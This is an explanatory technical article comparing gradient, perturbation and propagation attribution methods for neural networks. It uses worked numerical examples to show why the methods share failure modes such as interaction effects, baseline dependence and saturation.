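# Shared failure modes of gradient, perturbation and propagation attribution methods for neural networks

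## What attribution methods compute

Attribution methods score how much each part of a neural network's input, or each part of the network itself, contributed to a particular output. For a photograph that a classifier has labelled "gazelle", the method returns one number per pixel. For a language model's next word, it may return one number per word of the prompt, or one per internal unit. People use the scores to debug models, to check whether a prediction rests on something irrelevant, and to find which internal parts carry out a task. The methods work quite differently, but many of them fail in the same circumstances, and understanding why requires knowing exactly what each one calculates.

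### Outputs, gradients and baselines

A trained network is a function that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, called features, such as pixel brightnesses. It multiplies them by learned weights, adds learned constants called biases, applies a simple nonlinear activation function to each result, and repeats these steps over many layers. A common activation function is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$. A classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class, and a language model produces one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary.

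An attribution method explains a single number, so the analyst first chooses a scalar output $f(x)$. Usually this is the logit of one class. For a language model it is often the difference between two token logits, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" after the prompt "The capital of France is". The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally.

The gradient of $f$ is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Each one is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. One forward pass and then one backward pass through the network give all the derivatives, however many features there are.

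Talk of a contribution implies a comparison with something. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore define attribution relative to a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the features being absent, such as a black image or an all-zero vector for text. The attribution is a list of scores $s_1, \dots, s_d$, one per feature. A method has the property of completeness if the scores account for the whole change from the baseline:

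$$\sum_i s_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness, also called conservation or summation-to-delta, fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the input features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that one prediction gives only one equation for $d$ unknown scores, and infinitely many lists of scores satisfy it. Each method that has this property adds another rule to pick one list.

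A linear function makes the rules easy to compare. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, $f(x) = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. For investments of 100,000 and 1,000 dollars, the model predicts 115,000 dollars.

### Gradient methods

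The plain gradient uses $\partial f/\partial x_i$ as the score, to find the features the output is most sensitive to. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan and colleagues (2013) drew it as an image called a saliency map, which highlights the areas that matter for a given class. For the investor, the scores are 1.05 and 10, which are just the weights. They would be the same if she had put nothing into the second investment. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) makes this the main objection to sensitivity as an explanation, because a feature should count as relevant only if it is present and the classifier reacts to it.

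Gradient × input meets the objection by multiplying the two,

$$s_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which estimates how much the feature's present value adds to the output. The investor's scores become 105,000 and 10,000, and the ranking reverses. Neither ranking is a mistake. The gradient shows where an extra dollar would earn most, and the product shows where the 115,000 came from. Ancona and colleagues call the two kinds of score local and global attribution. The multiplication does bring in a baseline of zero without announcing it, so a feature whose value is zero can never receive a score.

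SmoothGrad is a remedy for visual noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed that the derivatives of an image classifier fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, and proposed averaging the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

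They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged this by eye because they had no correct map to compare against. Some versions average the absolute values of the derivatives instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that the signed average estimates the gradient of a blurred version of $f$, while the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

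Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Its purpose is to credit features whose effect the gradient at the input alone would miss:

$$s_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

To prove completeness, let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the line. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over features of $(x_i - x_i')$ times the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ at that point, so integrating $g'$ from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this integral also equals $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

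### Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods change the input and watch the output, so they need no derivatives. Occlusion, the simplest, removes one feature at a time and measures the drop:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x_i').$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across images in this way to learn whether a classifier had located the object or was using its surroundings. Each feature or patch requires a forward pass. The drops in output need not add up to the total change, because each one measures the effect of removing a single feature or patch while the rest stay in place.

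LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces the model near one input with a simple linear model that a person can read. The procedure divides the input into parts, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and draws random on/off masks $z'$ over them. For each mask it builds the corresponding input $z$ (with the switched-off patches greyed out, for an image) and records $f(z)$. It then fits $g(z') = \sum_i s_i z_i'$ by minimising

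$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\pi_x$ gives more weight to samples close to the original. At most $K$ coefficients may differ from zero, which keeps the explanation short. The fitted coefficients are the attribution scores.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Then

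$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

with $N$ the set of all features. The weights have a simple reading. Let the features arrive one by one in random order, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders.

The formula does not specify what "present" means for a network that always requires a full input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $S$. In practice, Lundberg and Lee often approximate this expectation by treating the features as independent. SHAP scores then sum to $f(x)$ minus the average prediction, so the average replaces the baseline output. Computing the scores exactly requires all $2^d$ subsets. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression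 like LIME's recovers the exact Shapley values if it uses every mask, drops the limit on the number of coefficients and weights a mask with $m$ features present by $(d-1)/\big[\binom{d}{m}\,m\,(d-m)\big]$. Kernel SHAP runs this regression on a sample of masks.

### Propagation methods

Propagation methods start from the output and hand a quantity back layer by layer until it reaches the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the best-known of them, LRP, to decompose a classifier's decision into contributions from single pixels. The quantity is called relevance. The output neuron begins with relevance $f(x)$, and every neuron $j$ then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

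$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ times the weight connecting it to $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of these terms plus the bias of $j$. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the fraction from becoming very large when $z_j$ is close to zero, and gives this rule its name, LRP-ε. Practitioners often mix rules within one network. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε-rule in the classification layer and a different rule in the convolutional layers to analyze tissue images.

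DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, explains differences from a baseline. It first runs the baseline through the network and records every neuron's activation. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference between the two runs, it gives each step of the network a multiplier, a kind of derivative over a finite distance. For a linear step the multiplier is the weight. For an activation function with input $z$ and output $y$, the Rescale rule sets it to

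$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z}.$$

The multipliers combine through the layers as derivatives do under the chain rule, and the score of feature $i$ is its combined multiplier times $\Delta x_i$. The aim is to let credit pass through neurons whose gradient is zero. The scores are complete in ordinary feed-forward networks, but Ancona and colleagues show that completeness can fail in networks that multiply activations by each other, as the gates of some recurrent networks do.

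The two propagation rules are closely related to the gradient. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for negligible $\epsilon$, LRP-ε scores can be computed by running ordinary backpropagation with the derivative of each activation function replaced by the ratio of its output to its input, then multiplying the result by $x_i$. For a ReLU, both the ratio and the derivative are 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. LRP-ε and gradient × input are therefore the same method on a network whose only activation functions are ReLUs.

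### One linear function, and one with a bend

The table gives every method's scores for the investor and for a second function, $f(x) = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$, which outputs 2 at $x = (3, 1)$. The baseline is zero in both cases.

| Method | Linear function, output 115,000 | Function with a ReLU, output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.05 and 10 | 1 and −1 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.05 and 10 | about 1 and −1, for small noise |
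| Gradient × input | 105,000 and 10,000 | 3 and −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 105,000 and 10,000 | 3 and −1 |
| LRP-ε (negligible ε) | 105,000 and 10,000 | 3 and −1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 105,000 and 10,000 | 3 and −1 |
| Occlusion | 105,000 and 10,000 | 2 and −1 |
| Shapley values | 105,000 and 10,000 | 2.5 and −0.5 |
| LIME (both features kept) | 105,000 and 10,000 | depends on the weighting of samples |

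On the linear function, every method that measures a contribution returns weight times value, because the derivative is the same everywhere and removing one feature doesn't change what another adds. Ancona and colleagues proved a general version for five of these methods (gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, LRP-ε, DeepLIFT and occlusion). Their scores correctly predict the effect of removing any set of features if and only if the model behaves linearly, and in that case the five methods give the same scores. The researchers also saw this agreement in practice, in a very shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. All the methods agreed, and the summed scores tracked the effect of deleting words almost perfectly for nearly every number of words deleted.

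A single ReLU is enough to make the methods give different scores. Removing $x_1$ from the second function lowers the output by 2 if $x_2$ is present and by 3 if it is absent. Occlusion therefore gives $x_1$ a score of 2, while its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. The occlusion scores sum to 1, though the output is 2.

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to $x$, and gradient × input equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Its attributions sum to the output, so Sarpong and Commey's condition that gradient × input is complete only for linear models is too strict.

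The other source of disagreement is the baseline, which matters even when the model is linear. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP score as $w_i(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$, the weight times the feature's distance from its average. Suppose the average investor puts 80,000 dollars into the first investment and 3,000 into the second. The scores are then 21,000 and −20,000, so the second investment's score has changed from positive to negative.

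### Scoring the parts of a network

In these formulas, $x_i$ can be an internal activation as well as an input, because an activation also has a value, a derivative and possible replacements. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for features and components share techniques and differ mainly in what they score.

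Much of the work on components concerns transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer holds one vector for each token and updates it over a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to the vector. Units called attention heads move information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. From every token's vector a head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $e_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key. (The network computes attention scores as it runs; they are not attribution scores.) The softmax function turns them into positive weights that sum to one,

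$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \exp(e_{il})},$$

and the head outputs the weighted average $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Raising one attention score therefore lowers the weight on every other token. Layer normalisation, which most transformers apply before each of these steps, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Every entry of the result depends on all the entries that went in, and doubling the whole vector changes almost nothing. Softmax and layer normalisation both make the network nonlinear, quite apart from its activation functions.

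Activation patching is the standard perturbation method for components. It needs two inputs, a clean one such as "The capital of France is" and a corrupted one such as "The capital of Italy is", and an output measure $f$, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". The analyst runs the network on each input and stores the activations. A third run uses the corrupted input again but overwrites the activation of one component $c$ with its clean value. The score is the amount of the original output that this restores:

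$$s_c = f(\text{corrupted, with } a_c \leftarrow a_c^{\text{clean}}) - f(\text{corrupted}).$$

One can also patch a component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean one. This is occlusion of that component, with the corrupted activation as the baseline.

Every component needs a patched run of its own. Attribution patching replaces all of these runs with a linear estimate,

$$s_c \approx (a_c^{\text{clean}} - a_c^{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_c},$$

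with the derivative taken on the corrupted run. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the derivatives for every component. In a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, activation patching takes 144 patched runs to cover the heads alone, while attribution patching covers the heads and all the neurons in three passes. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly as the activation moves from its corrupted to its clean value.

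## Why different attribution methods can fail in the same way

The methods that measure contributions agree on a linear function because one number per feature describes it completely. A nonlinear network is too complex for one number per feature to capture, so every method omits some information. Methods from different families often omit the same information because of how they are mathematically related.

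### Eight methods as fits of a linear model

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight well-known methods all do one job, which they call local function approximation. Each method fits a linear function $g$ to the network $f$ over some set of changed inputs, and the fitted coefficients are the attribution scores:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x, \xi).$$

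Here $\xi$ is a random change that is added to $x$ or multiplied by it to give a perturbed input $x_\xi$. The neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution $\xi$ is drawn from, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of linear functions, and $\ell$ is a loss that measures how far $g$ is from $f$. A loss is valid only if its average is zero exactly when $g$ matches $f$ at every perturbed input.

The eight methods need only two kinds of loss. Squared error compares the outputs of $f$ and $g$. Gradient matching compares their gradients, $\|\nabla_\xi f(x_\xi) - \nabla_\xi g(\xi)\|^2$, so it determines the coefficients of $g$ but not its constant term.

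| Method | Perturbed inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $x$ plus Gaussian noise whose spread shrinks to zero | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | $x$ plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| C-LIME (LIME with noise in place of masks) | $x$ plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| Gradient × input | $x$ times a number between $a$ and 1, as $a$ approaches 1 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | $x$ times a number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
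| LIME | $x$ with random features set to zero, weighted by closeness to $x$ | Squared error |
| Kernel SHAP | $x$ with random features set to zero, under the Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | $x$ with one random feature set to zero | Squared error on the drop in output |

In the SmoothGrad row, $g$ is linear and has the same gradient $w$ everywhere, so the loss is the average squared distance between $w$ and the sampled gradients of $f$. The loss is smallest when $w$ is the mean of those gradients, which is the SmoothGrad score. For Integrated Gradients, the derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$'s multiplier is $x_i$ times the ordinary partial derivative, so the mean is $x_i$ times the average partial derivative along the line from zero to the input.

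SmoothGrad, a gradient method, and C-LIME, a perturbation method, use the same neighbourhood but different losses. C-LIME never takes a derivative, yet with enough samples it returns the same scores as SmoothGrad. This follows from Stein's lemma for Gaussian noise, $\mathbb{E}[f(x+\xi)\,\xi] = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\xi)]$, which means that the average gradient can be calculated from how the outputs vary with the noise. Any systematic error in SmoothGrad's scores therefore also appears in C-LIME's.

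Methods can share a blind spot even if their scores generally differ. One example is $f(x) = \sin x_1 + \sin x_2$ at $x = (\pi, \pi)$. Setting either feature or both to zero leaves the output at 0, so occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP all give both features a score of zero. Han and colleagues use similar sums of sines to show that methods based on on/off masks can miss a function entirely. Integrated Gradients also returns zero here, because the positive slopes on the first half of the path cancel the negative slopes on the second half. The plain gradient, by contrast, is −1 for each feature.

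With their framework, Han and colleagues recommend that a method return the model's own weights whenever the model is linear. For continuous inputs, this favours the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, since the other five methods return each weight times the feature's value. The recommendation deserves some caution because, as the investment example showed, the weights measure sensitivity rather than contribution.

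### The no free lunch theorem

If each method fits $f$ over its own neighbourhood, perhaps one of them fits well over all neighbourhoods. Han and colleagues proved that none can unless $f$ is itself linear. Let

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \; \ell(f, g, x)$$

be the worst error, anywhere in the input domain, of the linear function whose worst error is smallest. Now take any explanation $g^*$ of $f$ around $x$, however small its error over its own neighbourhood. There is always another neighbourhood of $x$ in which the error of $g^*$ reaches at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

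To prove this, let $x_{\text{adv}}$ be the input where $g^*$ has its largest error over the whole domain, and let the new neighbourhood be the straight line from $x$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$. The maximum error of $g^*$ on that line is then its maximum error over the whole domain. This is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, because no linear function has a smaller maximum error than that.

For example, suppose the model is a single ReLU, $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, with inputs between −1 and 1, and we want to explain its output at $x = 0.5$. The plain gradient there is 1, which gives the line $g(x) = x$, and this equals $f$ from 0 to 1. The best line for the whole domain is $x/2 + 1/4$, which has a maximum error of 1/4, so with squared error $d(f, \mathcal{G}) = 1/16$. If the neighbourhood extends from 0.5 down to −1, the gradient's line has a squared error of 1 at $x = -1$.

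The bad neighbourhood in the proof may reach anywhere in the input domain, so "local" is a generous word for it. Someone who cares only about inputs between 0 and 1 has a flawless explanation in the plain gradient, and the theorem doesn't threaten it. What it rules out is a best explanation for every neighbourhood at once. (It concerns how well a linear function fits $f$; separate impossibility theorems concern what a user can infer from the scores.)

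Han and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a small network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. For 100 test inputs, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. If the ranking is good, the prediction should change little. When they set the features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

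This is weaker support for the theorem than it looks, because a purely linear model would produce the same split. Zeroing feature $i$ of a linear model changes the output by $w_i x_i$, which favours methods that multiply by the input. Adding noise changes it by $w_i$ times the noise, which favours methods that do not. Since $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero for a linear model, the theorem can't explain the split there. The experiment does show that a test based on perturbations favours the methods whose scores match its perturbations.

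### Propagation as a modified gradient

The framework leaves out most propagation methods. Han and colleagues exclude DeepLIFT and LRP because these methods can give different scores to two networks that compute exactly the same function, which a fit to the function alone could not do. They exclude guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it passes back through each ReLU, for the same reason and because its scores can be nearly independent of the model. They also exclude Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a convolutional layer by their average gradients and adds them into a coarse map, because its scores can be independent of the model. That seems a strong claim about Grad-CAM, since Sarpong and Commey describe the evidence from tests with randomised weights as partial or dependent on the variant.

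Ancona and colleagues bring LRP-ε and DeepLIFT back into contact with the gradient. A partial derivative is a sum over all paths $p$ from a feature to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes of the activation functions along it. Replacing each slope with some other quantity $r(z)$ gives a modified gradient:

$$\frac{\partial^{r} f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p} \Big( \prod_{p} w \; \prod_{p} r(z) \Big).$$

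For an activation function $\varphi$ with input $z$, $r(z)$ is the slope $\varphi'(z)$ in the ordinary gradient, the ratio $\varphi(z)/z$ in LRP-ε, and the Rescale multiplier $\Delta y/\Delta z$ in DeepLIFT.

LRP-ε and gradient × input are the same method under these conditions:

- Every activation function is a ReLU.
- Every layer uses the ε-rule, with ε small enough to ignore.
- The denominator of the rule includes the neuron's bias, so that the bias absorbs a share of the relevance.
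- No part of the network multiplies activations by each other, as gates and attention do.

Sarpong and Commey also require the network to have no biases, but this is unnecessary for gradient × input and LRP-ε to agree. For example, $f(x) = \max(0, x - 1)$ has an output of 2 at $x = 3$. Gradient × input gives 3. LRP-ε starts with a relevance of 2 and multiplies it by the feature's share, 3 divided by $3 - 1$, which also gives 3. The remaining −1 goes to the bias. The bias does break completeness, because the only feature scores 3 for an output of 2. A version of LRP-ε that left the bias out of the denominator would give 2, and the two methods would then differ.

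With other activation functions, the ratio can be far from the slope. The sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, equals about 0.5 when $z$ is near zero. At $z = 0.01$ its slope is 0.25, but its ratio of output to input is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to give meaningful scores in networks with sigmoids, and they suspect that these large ratios concentrate the scores on a few features. DeepLIFT avoids this problem by subtracting the baseline activation first. If $z$ is 0 on the baseline, DeepLIFT's multiplier at $z = 0.01$ is about 0.25.

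DeepLIFT is closer to Integrated Gradients. It replaces each activation function's slope with the average slope between baseline and input, while Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the whole network. Average slopes do not obey the chain rule, so the results can differ, but Ancona and colleagues found them highly correlated on most of their tasks, with a gated recurrent network as the exception. Their example function $\max(0, x_1 - 1) \cdot \max(0, x_2)$ multiplies two activations. At $x = (3, 2)$ the output is 4. DeepLIFT's rule covers the two ReLUs but not the multiplication, where Ancona and colleagues keep the ordinary gradient. Each feature then scores 4, so the total is 8, twice the output.

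### Independent and interaction effects

That double counting is not peculiar to DeepLIFT. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, trace it to a choice that every attribution method makes. They expand the network as a Taylor series around the baseline $x'$, a sum of terms in powers of the differences $x_i - x_i'$, and sort the terms by which features appear in them:

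$$f(x) = f(x') + \sum_i \psi(i) + \sum_{|S| > 1} J(S).$$

The independent effect $\psi(i)$ contains all terms that involve only feature $i$. The interaction effect $J(S)$ contains all terms that involve exactly the features in the set $S$, and it is zero if any of those features is at its baseline value. An attribution method assigns some fraction of each effect to each feature.

Their example is a classifier that scores how much a scene looks like a study room:

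$$f = 3 \cdot \text{book} + 2 \cdot \text{desk} \cdot \text{lamp} \cdot \text{book}.$$

Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three present and a baseline of zero, the output is 5. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects together have an interaction effect of 2. Deng and colleagues prove that $J(S)$ equals the Harsanyi dividend from game theory, so the interaction can be calculated from outputs on masked inputs, without derivatives. In this example, the dividend is the output with all three objects, minus the outputs for each pair, plus the outputs for each single object, minus the output for none: $5 - (3 + 3 + 0) + (3 + 0 + 0) - 0 = 2$.

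Occlusion gives the whole interaction to every feature involved, because removing any of the three objects eliminates it. Gradient × input does the same here, since the partial derivatives at the input are 5, 2 and 2. Shapley values divide the interaction equally among the features. Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to each feature's power in the term, so the shares are also equal when every power is 1.

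To include propagation methods in the comparison, one can build the same classifier with a ReLU, as $3 \cdot \text{book} + 2\max(0,\, \text{book} + \text{desk} + \text{lamp} - 2)$. This agrees with the original function on every combination of present and absent objects. LRP-ε must match gradient × input on this network, and the gradient is again 5, 2 and 2. In DeepLIFT, the ReLU's multiplier is 1/3 because its input rises by 3 from the baseline while its output rises by 1, so each object receives 2/3 of a point from the interaction.

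| Method | Family | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Gradient | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Occlusion | Perturbation | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| LRP-ε (ReLU version) | Propagation | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Shapley values | Perturbation | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT (ReLU version) | Propagation | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |

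Each family includes a method that counts the interaction three times and another that counts it once. An analyst therefore can't infer how a method treats interactions from whether it uses gradients, perturbations or propagation.

However, a small change to the original formula can break the agreement within each group of three. Suppose the classifier used $\text{lamp}^2$ in place of lamp. Its output is the same as before for a lamp that is either present or absent, so occlusion and Shapley values do not change. Gradient × input now gives the lamp 4, and Integrated Gradients gives it 1. Both depend on how the function behaves near or between 0 and 1, at inputs such as a lamp value of 0.5 that no scene contains.

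Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should leave almost no part of the expansion unexplained, assign no effect to uninvolved features, and assign each effect exactly once. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT pass all three tests. Occlusion fails the third, and gradient × input and LRP-ε fail the first. But methods that pass all three can still give different scores, as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do in the lamp example. Deng and colleagues do not claim that a method which passes is ideal.

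Their unification also has limitations. It derives the formula for gradient × input from an expansion around the input, but the other formulas from expansions around the baseline. An expansion around the baseline would give the book 3 and the other objects nothing, which is not what gradient × input returns. The results for propagation methods describe one layer at a time, and the theory requires smooth activation functions, so it covers ReLU networks only by approximation. Deng and colleagues tested seven of the fourteen formulas on simple digit classifiers, keeping terms up to second order, and found average errors below 3 per cent. But their baselines were noisy copies of the input, so the tests are little evidence of how accurate the formulas are with a distant baseline such as a black image.

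### What one score per feature cannot hold

Whether a method counts the interaction once or three times, its scores for desk and lamp cannot correctly predict the effect of every removal. Removing the desk lowers the output by 2 points, removing the lamp lowers it by 2, and removing both also lowers it by 2. To predict all three drops, the scores would have to satisfy $s_{\text{desk}} = 2$, $s_{\text{lamp}} = 2$ and $s_{\text{desk}} + s_{\text{lamp}} = 2$, which is impossible. Ancona and colleagues use this argument to prove their result about linear models, but it applies to any method that returns one number per feature, if the user adds the numbers up. A function of $d$ features can have $2^d - 1$ independent and interaction effects, but an attribution has only $d$ scores to represent them.

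The same limit applies to methods that score a network's components. Zhang and colleagues group attribution patching with the gradient methods for input features, and COAR, a linear approximation over a network's components, with LIME. Suppose that book, desk and lamp are three attention heads, with activations of 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Activation patching that restores one head at a time in the corrupted run gives scores of 3, 0 and 0, because the interaction needs all three heads. Attribution patching, which takes its gradient on the corrupted run, gives the same scores. An analyst who used one method to check the other would see them agree and conclude that the desk and lamp heads do nothing. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run instead gives 5, 2 and 2.

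Sarpong and Commey describe a method by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path between baseline and input, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing relevance backwards. When two methods make different choices, a disagreement between them can still reflect the model. With a common baseline, occlusion and Shapley values differ by $\sum_{S \ni i} (1 - 1/|S|)\, J(S)$ for feature $i$, which is zero for every feature if the model has no interactions. A gap between the two is therefore evidence of an interaction in the model, even though each method is working as designed. Sarpong and Commey's conclusion that such disagreements reflect the choices and not the model is too strong.

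The table sorts the main weaknesses by family. "All" marks a weakness that follows from the family's definition, and "some" marks one that depends on the particular method.

| Weakness | Gradient methods | Perturbation methods | Propagation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions do not fit into one score per feature | All | All | All |
| Scores depend on the baseline or perturbation | Some: Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, and gradient × input through its implicit zero | All | Some: DeepLIFT through its chosen baseline, LRP-ε through an implicit zero |
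| Saturation hides a feature that matters | Some: plain gradient, gradient × input | Some: occlusion, when other features hold the output up | Some: LRP-ε with ReLUs |
| Linear approximation error | Some: gradient × input and attribution patching | None for occlusion and activation patching, which measure the change; LIME has a fitting error instead | Some: LRP-ε with ReLUs |
| Instability under small changes | Some: mainly methods that use the gradient at one point | Some: LIME and Kernel SHAP also vary with the random sample | Some: LRP-ε, through the gradient's jumps or through very large ratios |
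| Different scores for networks that compute the same function | Some: methods that use a hidden layer, such as Grad-CAM | None for input features | Some: DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation, and LRP outside the conditions that make it a gradient method |

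## Saturation of activation functions and outputs

A network's output can depend on a feature even though small changes to that feature have no effect. This happens where a function has levelled off. The sigmoid rises steeply around zero, for example, but above an input of 5 it is within 1 per cent of its maximum, and raising the input further hardly matters. A feature $i$ is saturated at the input $x$, relative to a baseline $x'$, if the gradient predicts almost none of the effect of removing it:

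$$\left|(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right| \ll \left|f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x_i')\right|.$$

Saturation can occur in the output itself or in one activation function inside the network. If only one neuron is saturated, the gradient loses only the paths through that neuron, so the feature's score may be too small rather than zero.

A near-zero gradient can also mean that a feature is irrelevant or redundant. The table compares three functions at $x = (2, 2)$ with a baseline of zero.

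| Status of $x_1$ | Function | Gradient for $x_1$ | Drop on removing $x_1$, with $x_2$ present | Drop on removing $x_1$, with $x_2$ absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | $\min(x_2, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturated | $\min(x_1, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant | $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient is the same for a saturated feature, an irrelevant feature and a redundant feature. Occlusion identifies the saturated feature but doesn't distinguish the irrelevant one from the redundant one.

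### Two functions of one feature

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. Moving from a baseline of 0 to $x = 2$ raises the output by 1, and because $x$ is the only feature, it must be responsible for the whole increase.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The slope at $x = 2$ | 0 |
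| Gradient × input | $2 \times 0$ | 0 |
| LRP-ε | The ReLU outputs 0, so all the relevance goes to the output neuron's bias | 0 |
| Occlusion | $f(2) - f(0)$ | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 times the average slope, which is 1/2 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | The ReLU's input falls by 2 and its output by 1, so the multiplier is 1/2, times a difference of 2 | 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues write that LRP and DeepLIFT both use a baseline to step over flat regions. This isn't true of LRP-ε on a ReLU network, because there it is the same method as gradient × input.

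Occlusion succeeds because it moves the feature beyond the flat section, not because it avoids derivatives. Any reduction in $x$ smaller than 1, such as from 2 to 1.5, leaves the output at 1. SmoothGrad has the same problem. If $x$ ranges from 0 to 2, noise of 20 per cent of the range has a standard deviation of 0.4. Only about 0.6 per cent of the samples then fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the score is about 0.006. Sundararajan and colleagues object to LIME on similar grounds, since the region it samples may not extend beyond the flat section. This objection applies to versions of LIME that add small amounts of noise, but a version that switches the feature off entirely compares $f(2)$ with $f(0)$ and gives a score of 1.

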